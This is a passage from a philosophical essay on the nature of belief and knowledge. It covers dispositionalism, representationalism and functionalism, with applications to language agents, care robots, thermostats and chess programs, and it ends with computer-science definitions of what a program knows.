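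Other philosophers put the exceptions into the definition. According to *Acting Upon Uncertain Beliefs*, Ross and Schroeder hold that believing P partly consists in a disposition to treat P as true in reasoning whenever it is relevant, though some contexts can override this disposition. Locke instead requires the disposition only in certain choice situations, but nothing can override it there. Suppose a nurse believes that a patient isn't allergic to penicillin, but checks his chart before giving him any because a mistake could kill him. For Ross and Schroeder, the danger overrides her disposition. Locke can say that she still has the belief if she would consistently rely on it when less was at stake.

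"Other things being equal" works less well for finks. We can say that things aren't equal when a question changes what someone believes, but then we are using the idea of belief to decide which tests count. The phrase doesn't help with mimics, because it covers only missing responses, and the actor gives the expected one. We can rule the actor out by the rest of the stereotype, because he won't go to the drawer when a client needs a pill. A being that imitated *everything* a believer does would be harder to rule out, and whether it had the belief might depend on whether belief requires experience.

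### Is the definition circular?

In 1957, Roderick Chisholm objected that a belief by itself doesn't lead to any particular behaviour. In Schwitzgebel's illustration, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes. This disposes him to go there if he wants to pick her up and knows the way. If he is hiding from her, the same belief will keep him away. So we can't define the belief by his behaviour without mentioning what he wants and what else he believes. If we then define what he wants by his behaviour, we have to mention his beliefs again, and the definition seems circular.

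Stalnaker responds by defining belief and desire together. You can't work out x from x + y = 10 alone, but if you also know that x − y = 4, you can work out that x is 7 and y is 3. Likewise, you can't work out what Geronimo believes from any single action, but his dispositions as a whole may fit only one combination of beliefs and desires.

Ramsey had already shown how one might separate beliefs from desires in practice. Suppose a woman prefers a day at the seaside to a day at work, and cares how a coin lands only when a prize depends on it. We offer her two gambles. In one, she gets the seaside if the coin lands heads and work if it lands tails; in the other, the prizes are swapped. If she has no preference between the gambles, her degree of belief in heads must be one half, and we've found this out without knowing how much she prefers the seaside. We can now use the coin to measure her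 desires. For example, if she is indifferent between one of these gambles and a day in the garden, she values the garden halfway between work and the seaside. Once we have a scale of how much she values things, we can use it instead of money to measure her other beliefs.

This method relies on behaviour and on the assumptions that the woman's choices are consistent and that she believes we will keep our promises. More than one combination of beliefs and desires may also fit what a person does. The nurse may open the second drawer because she wants the client to have the pills and thinks they are there, or because she wants him to go without and thinks they are somewhere else. Watching her for longer makes the second explanation less plausible, but we could keep it by attributing ever stranger beliefs and desires to her.

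Stalnaker concluded that people's actions alone don't determine what they believe, so he added a condition about causes. Roughly, to believe P is to be in a state that, when conditions are good, a person is in *because* P is true. If seeing the pills in the second drawer put the nurse in her present state, that supports the ordinary explanation of what she does.

Schwitzgebel has less need to escape the circle, because he wants only to say when a person has a particular belief, not to translate all talk about minds into talk about behaviour. He can therefore mention Geronimo's desires. On Schwitzgebel's account, Geronimo's feelings and silent thoughts also count towards whether he has the belief, even if he never leaves the house. More recently, Schwitzgebel has suggested that the terms for cognitive dispositions could in principle be eliminated all at once by "Ramsification", a technique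 used by functionalists and named after Ramsey.

### Stored representations

The main rival to dispositionalism is *representationalism*. On this view, believing that there is beer in the fridge means having a representation with that content stored in one's mind, ready for use in reasoning. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes it as probably the dominant view in recent philosophy. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) defends it, arguing that stored representations explain findings in psychology that dispositions can't.

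In one of these findings, people asked to make a pile of the spades and clubs are much faster, and make fewer mistakes, than people asked to make a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that the second group's belief about the task is built from different parts, including two negations, and takes extra work to use. A dispositionalist can say that one group is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but that only repeats the result, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want to know where these dispositions come from.

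They also cite an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants did a dull task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell other people it was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who lied for $1 were left with the uncomfortable thought that they had behaved badly, which they got rid of by coming to believe the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this shows that beliefs are inner states that interact with one another and follow psychological laws. But the experiment measured what people said about the task, so it is weaker evidence than the card-sorting result about what form their beliefs take.

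They think Geraldine has two contradictory beliefs in separate stores, and that different situations activate different ones. This would also explain why she is so hard on her friend. Hearing about another teenager's drug use would activate both beliefs, and criticizing the friend would relieve the resulting discomfort. They agree that ordinary talk about belief doesn't clearly settle what she believes, but they see this as a fault in ordinary talk.

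Schwitzgebel offered several replies before their paper came out, after arguing with Mandelbaum and Ned Block at a seminar. The most conciliatory, in his blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), is that both sides could be right, because perhaps people have the dispositions of a believer as a result of having the right representations. The card-sorting result would then show how humans come to have certain dispositions, which dispositionalists can accept.

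Schwitzgebel thinks this reply concedes too much, because it's not clear which representations people are supposed to have. The nurse believes that the pills are in the second drawer, that they are in the second drawer on the left, and that they are where they were yesterday. It's not clear whether one of these beliefs caused her to go to the drawer or all three did. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, calls this the Problem of Causal Specification. A related problem is determining which of the many nearly redundant representations a person has stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems to believe that there are fewer than 127, but she has probably never thought about it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that experiments can help answer such questions. All else being equal, people should take longer to judge something they have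 to work out than something they have stored.

Schwitzgebel says he would give up dispositionalism if scientists found the structure that people have when they believe a particular thing. But he argues that we want to know what people believe because we care about what they will do and feel. If aliens acted, reasoned and felt just as we do but had very different inner workings, we would want a word for what they and human believers have in common, and he thinks "belief" is already that word.

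Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that the nature of belief depends on what best explains the evidence, regardless of what we care about. They make a serious case that humans have stored representations, and the card-sorting result is hard to explain without them. But all the evidence comes from humans, so it doesn't show that a creature without such representations would have no beliefs. Similarly, discovering what makes people hot-tempered wouldn't show that aliens who lack that mechanism can't be hot-tempered.

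### The party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide dispositional theories into *narrow* and *wide*. Wide theories include dispositions to have conscious experiences. Narrow theories exclude these, but may include cognitive dispositions as well as behavioural ones. Stalnaker's theory is narrow and Schwitzgebel's is wide.

They apply both kinds to the language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023. These agents are characters in Smallville, a simulated town where they perceive and act through descriptions in ordinary English. A program records each agent's observations in a file called a memory stream. A language model then picks out the important and relevant memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

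One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that, for such an agent, believing P is having a sentence in its memory stream that states P, and desiring something is having a sentence there that states that the agent desires it.

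On a narrow theory, whether the agent has beliefs and desires depends on the pattern of dispositions that these sentences help to produce. The agent is disposed to invite people, which would tend to bring about a successful party if its records of the town were true, so it meets Stalnaker's definition of desiring one. If it has recorded that the guests want music and is disposed to arrange music, then it is disposed to do what would serve its goal if they did want music, which is what Stalnaker means by believing that they do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on all viable narrow theories. They add that the sentences would satisfy many representationalists too, since the sentences have content and help to cause the agent's actions.

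A single party is limited evidence of belief, because a believer's dispositions have to hold in many different circumstances. If a resident mentioned that the venue had flooded, the agent should move the party, warn the guests and stop telling people the old address. An agent that only moved the party would fit the belief poorly. The agents' design gives some reason to expect the whole pattern of behavior, but only testing could show how reliably they produce it.

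Narrow theories may also count too many things as having beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on Stalnaker's definitions, even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Someone who finds this absurd might require a richer set of dispositions for belief. Schwitzgebel's stereotype for believing that a door is locked includes telling people so and drawing conclusions from it, and a program that merely learned to avoid the door would match very little of that stereotype.

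Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires experience. If advanced aliens visited us, they argue, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs without being sure that they were conscious. They also object that Schwitzgebel never showed that his theory explains more than a narrower one limited to cognitive dispositions. In his more recent paper, Schwitzgebel answers that we want to know about people's inner lives as well as their behaviour, and that we would hesitate to ascribe a belief to someone who kept asserting it while inwardly thinking the opposite. On his account, if the party planner has no experiences, it is at best an in-between case. Geraldine is in between because her dispositions conflict, whereas the party planner would lack a whole class of dispositions.

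## How does functionalism define a mental state by its causal role?

Functionalists define a belief as an inner state with certain typical causes and effects, some of which are other mental states. They differ from dispositionalists, who identify a belief with a pattern of responses, whatever produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the functionalist view with a simplified account of pain. Pain tends to result from injury, to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the pain to stop, and to cause wincing or moaning unless some stronger desire prevents it. On this account, any creature with an inner state that plays this role is in pain, whatever the state is made of.

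### A drinks machine with two states

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed an early version of functionalism in the 1960s, with the computer as his model. We can write a simple program as a table that gives the output and next state for each combination of state and input. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block explains Putnam's idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

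| | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nickel** | Give nothing; go to state 2 | Give a Coke; go to state 1 |
| **Dime** | Give a Coke; stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

If you put a nickel into the machine when it is in state 1, nothing comes out, but the machine goes into state 2. Another nickel will now get you a Coke, and a dime will get you a Coke and your change.

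The table doesn't describe state 2 in any other way. In one machine it might be a lever in the down position, in another an electric charge, and in a third a man behind the panel holding a nickel. We don't even need the name "state 2". A machine is in that state if and only if all of the following are true:

- It has two states, A and B.
- In A, a nickel produces nothing and puts the machine in B, while a dime produces a Coke and leaves it in A.
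- In B, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel, and either coin puts the machine in A.
- The machine is now in B.

Block (2007) points out in *What Is Functionalism?* that the names of the Coke machine's states get their whole meaning from the words for coins and Cokes, plus some logic. The machine doesn't have to receive another coin to be in state 2, because the table covers what it would do if it received one. A broken machine that gives a Coke for every nickel would respond correctly to the next nickel, but it isn't in state 2 because it wouldn't then go into a state where a nickel gets nothing.

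Nobody thinks that the Coke machine wants anything, but Putnam's hypothesis was that a person has a much more complicated table, with probabilities in place of certainties, and that being in pain, for example, is being in one of the states in that table. One difficulty is that each state in a table is a state of the whole system, so the system can be in only one at a time. But a nurse can believe that the pills are in drawer two, want a cup of tea and hear the phone all at once, and a colleague may share only the belief. Most functionalists now use a method that lets a person be in several of the defined states at once.

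### Lewis's method and the care robot

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces this method with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names used this way, but they can follow the story because X is whoever did what the detective says X did. If they learn that the story is true only of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, they must conclude that X is Plum.

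Lewis treats words for mental states like the names in the detective's story. His version of the story is common-sense psychology, which he assembles from *platitudes*, claims about the mind that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. He doesn't think anyone invented the word "belief" as part of a theory, but he hypothesizes that it means what it would have meant if someone had.

Here is a four-line theory of the robot that fetches pills:

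1. Pills going into drawer two in front of the camera tend to cause the belief that the pills are in drawer two.
2. The arrival of pill time tends to cause the desire to deliver the pills.
3. That belief and that desire together tend to cause the intention to open drawer two.
4. That intention tends to cause the robot to roll to drawer two and open it.

The theory contains three mental terms, for a belief, a desire and an intention. We replace each of them with a variable, using the same variable wherever the term occurs, and claim that some states fill the places:

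There are states x, y and z such that

1. pills going into drawer two in front of the camera tend to cause x,
2. the arrival of pill time tends to cause y,
3. x and y together tend to cause z, and
4. z tends to cause the robot to roll to drawer two and open it.

Philosophers call this the theory's *Ramsey sentence*. If we abbreviate the four lines as T(x, y, z) and write ∃ for "there is", the sentence is ∃x∃y∃z T(x, y, z). To define the belief, we add that the robot is in the first of these states:

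The robot believes that the pills are in drawer two if and only if ∃x∃y∃z [T(x, y, z) and the robot is in x].

The definition of the desire is the same except that it ends with "the robot is in y". This lets functionalists escape Chisholm's circle. The definition of the belief still refers to the desire, but only as a state y with certain causes and effects, so we can use the definition without already knowing what a desire is.

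Some platitudes may be false, so Lewis requires only that most of them hold. If "most" means at least three out of four, it is enough for the robot's states to satisfy any three of the four lines. So a robot that wants to deliver pills when a nurse presses a button, rather than at pill time, could still have the belief. In 1972, Lewis also assumed that only one set of states would fit the theory, and was inclined to say that if two sets fitted equally well, the mental terms named nothing. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he leaned towards the view that it would then be indeterminate which set they named.

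The four lines cover only one belief about one drawer. To avoid a separate term for every possible belief, Lewis treats believing as a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. We could rewrite line 1 to apply to any drawer, and a robot could satisfy it by storing a number that determines which drawer it opens. But this wouldn't explain why storing a 2 relates the robot to the proposition that the pills are in drawer two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one proposal, that storing a 2 relates the robot to this proposition if the causal relations among the robot's states mirror the logical relations among propositions. For example, storing a 2 should tend to remove any state that represents drawer two as empty.

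### The role and what fills it

The state x might be a number in a memory chip in one robot and the position of a metal wheel in an older model, yet play the same role in both. Functionalists call mental states *multiply realizable* because different physical states can play the same role. They have used this idea against the view that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. That view seems to imply that creatures with brains unlike ours can't share our beliefs, however similar they are to us in other ways.

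Block warns that things made of different materials can still share a physical property. A wooden spoon and a metal one can have the same temperature, because their molecules can have the same average energy. Functionalists therefore have to argue that the possible machines in state 2 have no physical property in common that sets them apart from everything else. It is hard to think of one that the lever, the charge and the man with the nickel might share.

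Functionalists disagree about whether the belief is the role or the state that fills it. *Role functionalists* identify the belief with the property of being in some state that plays the role, so both robots have the same belief. *Realizer functionalists*, including Lewis, identify it with the state itself. Lewis reasons that if the belief is whatever plays a certain role, and the stored number plays that role, then the belief is the stored number. By the same reasoning, the belief in the older robot is the position of the wheel.

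It seems natural that two creatures with very different insides could share a belief, and this favours role functionalism. But realizer functionalists can explain more easily how beliefs cause behaviour. If the stored number switches on the motors, it's not clear what the more abstract property of being in *some* state with that role would add to the causal explanation. Both sides will still say that each robot has the belief, because each has a state that fills the role.

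### Common sense or psychology

Which theory supplies the roles matters more. Lewis takes them from common sense. Block contrasts this with *psychofunctionalism*, which takes them from scientific psychology.

A much more capable robot could fit nearly all the platitudes about belief. It could find out where things are by looking and asking, draw obvious conclusions, change its mind when it gets new evidence, and act sensibly on what it has learned. But its memories might never fade, and it might pick the non-diamonds and non-hearts out of a pack of cards as fast as the spades and clubs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum stressed that people are much slower at the first task. Some psychologists have explained forgetting by the decay of memory traces, which stress or emotion can affect.

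A common-sense functionalist will count the robot as a believer. Everyone knows that people forget things, but the robot needs to fit only most of the platitudes. A psychofunctionalist who thinks these findings reveal part of the role that defines belief will conclude that the robot has no beliefs, because none of its states behaves as the theory requires.

In other cases psychofunctionalism is the more inclusive view. Block imagines that surgeons remove a brain for cleaning and an accident then destroys its body. The brain still receives signals from artificial sense organs but can't move anything. It lacks the usual connections between thought and movement that common sense relies on, yet it might have almost all the thoughts it had before. Psychofunctionalists can allow for this by counting nerve signals as its outputs. Sydney Shoemaker suggested that common-sense functionalists could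 say the brain has a mind because it could control a normal body without any change to its internal structure. Block replies that only science can establish this, which makes the suggestion a retreat to psychofunctionalism.

### Inner states and outward patterns

Two robots can behave in exactly the same way but work differently inside. Suppose that when the first robot's camera detects pills going into drawer two, the robot updates a single record of where the pills are, which its driving program, speech program and alarm all use. When the second robot's camera detects the same thing, it sets three separate instructions: to open drawer two at pill time, to say "drawer two" if anyone asks where the pills are, and to sound the alarm if a stranger opens that drawer. If the camera detects someone moving the pills, all three instructions change together, so the robots always respond alike.

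For a dispositionalist who considers only outward behaviour, either both robots believe that the pills are in drawer two or neither does. A functionalist can distinguish them. Suppose that, on our theory, a single state, the belief, causes the fetching, the answer and the alarm. The first robot has such a state, and an engineer who deleted its record would remove all three responses. If she deleted one of the second robot's instructions, the other two would still work. We could call the three instructions together a single state, but each response would depend on only part of it. Block described a more extreme machine that takes every reply from a stored list.

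Geach asked what makes a skater's many separate abilities a single piece of knowledge. Functionalism suggests that they are a single piece because they all depend on the same inner state. The drawback is that the second robot may lack the belief even though it can do everything the first robot can.

The Coke machine is too simple to show this difference. Any machine that would respond correctly to every series of coins has states that fit the table, as long as we count as a single state all the inner conditions that lead to the same future responses. The difference between the two theories appears when we require several states at once and specify which cause which.

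Some dispositionalists come close to functionalism. Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to enter other mental states, and Stalnaker requires a belief to have the right kind of cause. But Ryle denied that having a disposition means being in a particular state. He thought that calling a glass brittle means only that it breaks easily, and doesn't identify something that causes it to break. Functionalists, by contrast, think a belief is a real state inside the believer that causes what she does.

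They can therefore ascribe beliefs even when the usual behaviour is missing. Lewis allows for a completely and incurably paralysed person who has a rich mental life but no disposition to behave in any way. Her states can still qualify as beliefs because of the role such states *typically* play. Similarly, if crossed wires in one robot make a stored 2 send it to the linen cupboard, we might still say it believes the pills are in drawer two, because a stored 2 has the usual effects in other robots of its make.

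This makes an individual's beliefs depend on what is normal for its kind. *Of Mice and Madmen* objects that Lewis's recipe would let us interpret anyone as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. Even if that objection goes too far, Lewis's idea is hard to apply to a robot that is the only one of its kind, because there are no others to show what its states typically do.

### Block's dilemma

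A motorized cabinet with a camera and a clock could satisfy the four-line theory, but hardly anyone would say it had beliefs. Block calls a theory *liberal* if it ascribes mental states to things that don't have them, and *chauvinist* if it denies them to things that do. He argues that functionalists have found no way to avoid both faults.

To show that functionalism can be too liberal, Block imagines a human-looking body with a crowd of little men in its head. A card on a bulletin board shows the current state, and lights show the inputs. One man's only job is to wait until the card reads G and light 17 goes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. Together, the men carry out your whole machine table. In another version, the billion people of China do this by two-way radio for an hour. On Putnam's theory, either system would have your mental states, but Block thinks there is good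 reason to doubt this, especially for feelings such as pain.

Psychofunctionalists can demand a closer resemblance to human psychology, but then they risk chauvinism. Suppose we meet Martians who enjoy our films, trade with us and publish philosophy journals. Psychologists later discover that Martians process information very differently from us, perhaps relying on stored answers where we work things out. Block thinks it would be crude prejudice to conclude from this that Martians don't think. One could raise the same objection against a psychofunctionalist who denied that the robot with the perfect memory had beliefs.

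The dilemma also arises for inputs and outputs. If the outputs must be movements of arms and legs, we exclude creatures shaped like snakes and creatures that communicate by magnetic fields. If we number the outputs without saying what they are, we include far too much. A rich enough man could perhaps manipulate Bolivia's economy until its credits, debits and growth rates were related in the same way as his own inputs, outputs and mental states. Block is certain that an economy couldn't have a mind. A system that only receives and produces text would fail a definition that requires limb movements but might meet one that only numbers the outputs.

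Putnam had tried to rule out swarms of bees by stipulating that a creature that feels pain can't be made of parts that each have the right organization to feel pain. Block responds by imagining tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. Over several years, your body comes to consist mainly of these ships. You would presumably go on thinking and feeling as before, so having intelligent parts can't disqualify the crowd of people in the head.

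Lewis suggests a more promising way to describe outputs. When a footballer passes to a team-mate, we can say that her body moved in a way that, on a flat field in normal gravity, would have sent the ball to the team-mate. This description assumes only that she has some sort of foot, not a mind or a human shape, so it could also fit an alien. It applies to more than human bodies but is much more specific than a numbered list, although we would need similar descriptions for other kinds of behaviour.

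Psychofunctionalists could also look for a universal psychology that covers every creature with a mind. Block accepts that this would solve the problem, but thinks we can't know whether such a science is possible. Researchers would have to start with a rough idea of which creatures have minds and hope to find laws that apply to most of them. Other psychofunctionalists see no problem, because they think it is right that only psychologically similar creatures share mental states.

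Lewis (1983), in his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, rejects the charge that functionalism leaves out feelings. He argues that a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how pain feels. He admits that science lessons can't teach someone what Vegemite tastes like. But he thinks a person who has never tasted it lacks abilities, such as recognizing or imagining the taste, rather than information. So even if functionalism is a complete theory of pain, someone could know all of it and still lack the corresponding abilities.

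Block recognizes that his worry about liberalism is weaker for beliefs than for feelings. He thinks two people could be functionally alike even if red things look to one the way green things look to the other. But he finds it hard to see how they could be functionally alike if one believed that p is true and q is false and the other believed the reverse. He also considers the possibility that remembering something is storing a sentence-like object that expresses it. If it is, we may have reason to say that the whole system remembers something when one of the little men stores such an object.

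### Why a definition of belief is not enough

A functionalist definition of belief that avoided Block's dilemma would still not define knowledge, because if somebody moves the pills while the robot is charging, the stored 2 keeps its role but the robot's belief becomes false.

Block makes a similar point with a newly created, cell-for-cell duplicate of you. The duplicate is functionally equivalent to you, but if you remember your bar mitzvah, it doesn't remember having one, because it never had one. It may also not know things you know. Block therefore thinks functionalism applies only to *narrow* mental states, those that depend only on what is inside the person.

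Even beliefs may not be narrow. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers and taps seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. Your counterpart there has never had contact with water, so on Putnam's view he doesn't share your belief that water is wet. In a simpler case, two identical robots in different care homes may each store a 2, but each has a belief about the drawer in its own building, so one belief may be true while the other is false.

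A functionalist could extend the role to include the pills. Knowing that the pills are in drawer two might then require a state that is caused by their being there and would change if they moved. The robot with the outdated belief would fail this test. But the test would also depend on things outside the robot, so two robots with the same program and the same stored number could get different results.

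The alternative is to keep the definition of belief narrow and add truth as a separate condition. That would also exclude the outdated belief, but true belief isn't enough for knowledge, since Gettier's Smith had a true belief about the man who would get the job and still didn't know. Others, including Williamson, don't define knowledge in terms of belief, because they take knowing to be a mental state in its own right.

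## How have computer scientists defined what a program knows?

A functionalist definition of belief leaves open what more it takes to know something. Computer scientists have tried to directly define what programs know, partly because they already talk about programs knowing things when they design and repair them. One approach, also used by Dennett, is to attribute to a program the knowledge and goals that best explain what it does. Another is to define what a program knows as whatever must be true of the world whenever the program is in its present state.

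### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy helped found the field of artificial intelligence and gave it its name. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) says that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it.

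Ascribing beliefs to a machine can be legitimate without being very useful. McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He says it can have three beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. Its goal is that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heating is on, who won the Battle of Waterloo, or what its own beliefs are. The thermostat doesn't have to understand the concept of being too cold, because the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. McCarthy admits that engineers can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs or goals to them. He chose the example because it is simple, and partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy.

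Ascribing beliefs is more useful with complicated machines. McCarthy's house was once too hot upstairs, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the fault was a stuck valve. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but nothing in the system registered that the valve had failed. Similarly, if a shared computer won't run a user's program, a technician can ask whether the system believes the user has used up his quota. She can often test this without knowing much about how the system works. Even with the system's complete program, she might not be able to observe its current state, and simulating it could take too long.

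McCarthy proposes tests to limit which beliefs people ascribe to a machine, and he applies them to the whole set of beliefs. The set should be fairly consistent, include some obvious consequences of its members, and change sensibly when new information arrives. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals, and if it makes statements, it should believe them unless it has a reason to lie. A smaller set of beliefs is also better than a larger one that explains no more, which rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone.

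McCarthy compares this with deciphering a coded message. We can't prove that our solution is the only one, but we almost never find two unless the message is very short. A thermostat does so little that it is like a very short message. He mentions another set of beliefs that might fit it equally well: one about what the temperature is and one about what it should be.

These are tests for belief. McCarthy gives no separate test for knowledge, but he does say that a thermostat can know things. If somebody cuts the wires to the furnace, he would still like to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this might help someone fix it. Similarly, a robot with a jammed wheel may still know where the pills are.

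### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the *physical stance*, the computer's opponent would apply the laws of physics to its circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the *design stance*, she would follow its program step by step, assuming nothing breaks down. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. She would do better to take the *intentional stance*, in which she assumes that the computer wants to win and has information about where the pieces are, works out its best move, and expects it to make that move.

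This method assumes that the computer is rational. Dennett explains why with the example of a mouse that believes there is a cat to its left and that, if there is, it had better not go left. We can't predict what the mouse will do unless we also assume that it will draw the conclusion. So we start by assuming that a system believes whatever follows from its beliefs, and we lower our estimate of its rationality when it makes mistakes. If it makes too many, we have to go back to the design stance.

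McCarthy agreed with Dennett about why we should ascribe beliefs to machines, but thought Dennett credited the chess programs with too much. Almost all their beliefs were about particular positions. No program of the time could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn and White may be able to cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. An opponent who assumed the computer understood this would sometimes predict the wrong move.

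In 1971, Dennett thought it made no difference whether we used the word "beliefs" or another word for what we ascribe to the computer. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes the bolder claim that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, a robot believes that the pills are in the drawer if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. This is a form of *interpretationism*, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain what it does.

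Critics complain that interpretationism attributes beliefs to thermostats, and perhaps to everything. Dennett considers the lectern he is speaking from. If we say it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. He answers that we already knew it wouldn't move and chose the beliefs to fit. But an engineer doesn't need the intentional stance to predict a thermostat either, and brilliant Martian physicists might not need it to predict us, because they could calculate every movement of our bodies from the particles that make them up.

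Dennett thinks we would still be believers if such Martians arrived. Suppose one of them calculates how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move when he orders 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martian doesn't see what these movements have in common, he is missing a real pattern in human behaviour, however accurate his predictions.

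This is a good reason to count people as believers, but it applies to thermostats too. McCarthy points out that thermostats that measure temperature in different ways can all have the same three beliefs. Dennett accepts that a thermostat is an intentional system, but calls it a degenerate case. Its states are hardly about temperature, because we could connect the same control mechanism to other devices to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The thermostat believes at most that something or other is too much one way or the other.

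Suppose we give the thermostat an eye that can recognize shivering people, ears so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. We also let it choose its own fuel and check the draught-proofing. The more we add, the fewer things the device could control other than the heating of a room, and the more reason we have to say that its beliefs are about the temperature of this room. Dennett doesn't name a point where real belief begins, so he has no answer for someone who thinks that a thing either has beliefs or doesn't. But if belief comes in degrees, saying that a thermostat has a trace of it is less absurd.

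### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, thought that his colleagues had a clear idea of how programs represent things but only a vague one of what programs know. His proposal builds on the different levels at which we can describe the same computer. An electrical engineer describes its voltages, a logic designer its bits and a programmer its symbols. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) adds a higher level, which describes the computer as an agent with goals, actions it can take and a body of knowledge. The agent's behavior follows one law, the *principle of rationality*: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

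He then defines knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent that lets us compute its behaviour from this principle. If the care robot's goal is to deliver the pills, and it goes straight to the second drawer, we can explain this by ascribing to it the knowledge that the pills are there, without knowing how it stores that knowledge. To predict what the robot will do next, we can imagine having its goals and knowledge, and ask what we would do.

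The principle doesn't always determine what an agent will do. If two actions lead to the goal, Newell says that the agent selects both as candidates, and the principle doesn't determine which it will take. If the agent has two goals, it will prefer an action that achieves both, but there may not be one. He illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors. One has a tiger behind it, and the other has a beautiful woman whom he would have to marry. The princess knows which is which and signals to him, but we never learn which door she chose. Newell says we couldn't work out her choice even if we knew everything she knew, because she wants him to live but doesn't want to lose him to a rival. He concludes that the knowledge level is "radically incomplete", and that we can predict some behaviour only by looking at the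 program.

Newell's method is much like Dennett's, but Newell is more of a realist about levels. He thinks they are features of machines and not merely points of view, since we can't describe just any electrical circuit as a computer running a program. So he presents the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong.

Newell's definition also doesn't mention truth. If somebody moves the pills overnight, we can still ascribe to the robot the "knowledge" that they are in the second drawer, and so predict that it will go there. Most philosophers would call this a false belief. So what Newell calls knowledge is closer to what philosophers call belief.

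### What is in a knowledge base?

An *expert system* is a program that gives advice by applying rules collected from human experts. Engineers call its store of facts and rules a *knowledge base*. One of the best-known expert systems is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to help doctors identify and treat infections. It worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the evidence that would support it. Newell thinks that MYCIN's main contribution was to capture what medical experts know, and that its method of reasoning was fairly ordinary.

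According to Newell, a program like this doesn't know a fact just because the fact is written in its knowledge base, since a data structure does nothing by itself. Dennett makes a similar point about a man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English. In a sense he possesses the information in it, but not in the sense in which a chess computer must possess information to choose a move. Similarly, a medical program would possess a list of drug allergies only in the first sense if no part of the program could read it.

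Newell also thinks that an agent can know far more than anyone has written down. A chess position takes only a few lines to record, but a good player who knows it also knows whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on without any obvious limit. Her knowledge depends on both the record and what she can work out from it. Newell sums this up by saying that a representation consists of knowledge plus access to it.

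On Newell's view, a program can have knowledge even if it would never be able to use it in time. When engineers say that a table holds certain knowledge, they mean that some process could use the table to select actions, even if nobody has written that process yet or it would take too long to be useful. When they say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that no amount of processing by the existing program would help.

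### Knowledge as what a state rules out

In the 1980s, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and their colleagues needed a definition of knowledge for *distributed systems*, groups of computers that work together by sending one another messages. Stanley Rosenschein, who worked on robots at the research institute SRI, used much the same definition. All of them adapted the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 idea that to know something is to be able to rule out every possibility in which it is false.

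A component's *local state* is everything stored in it at a given moment, including its latest sensor readings and any saved messages. The component knows p in a given situation if and only if p is true in every possible situation in which it has the same local state.

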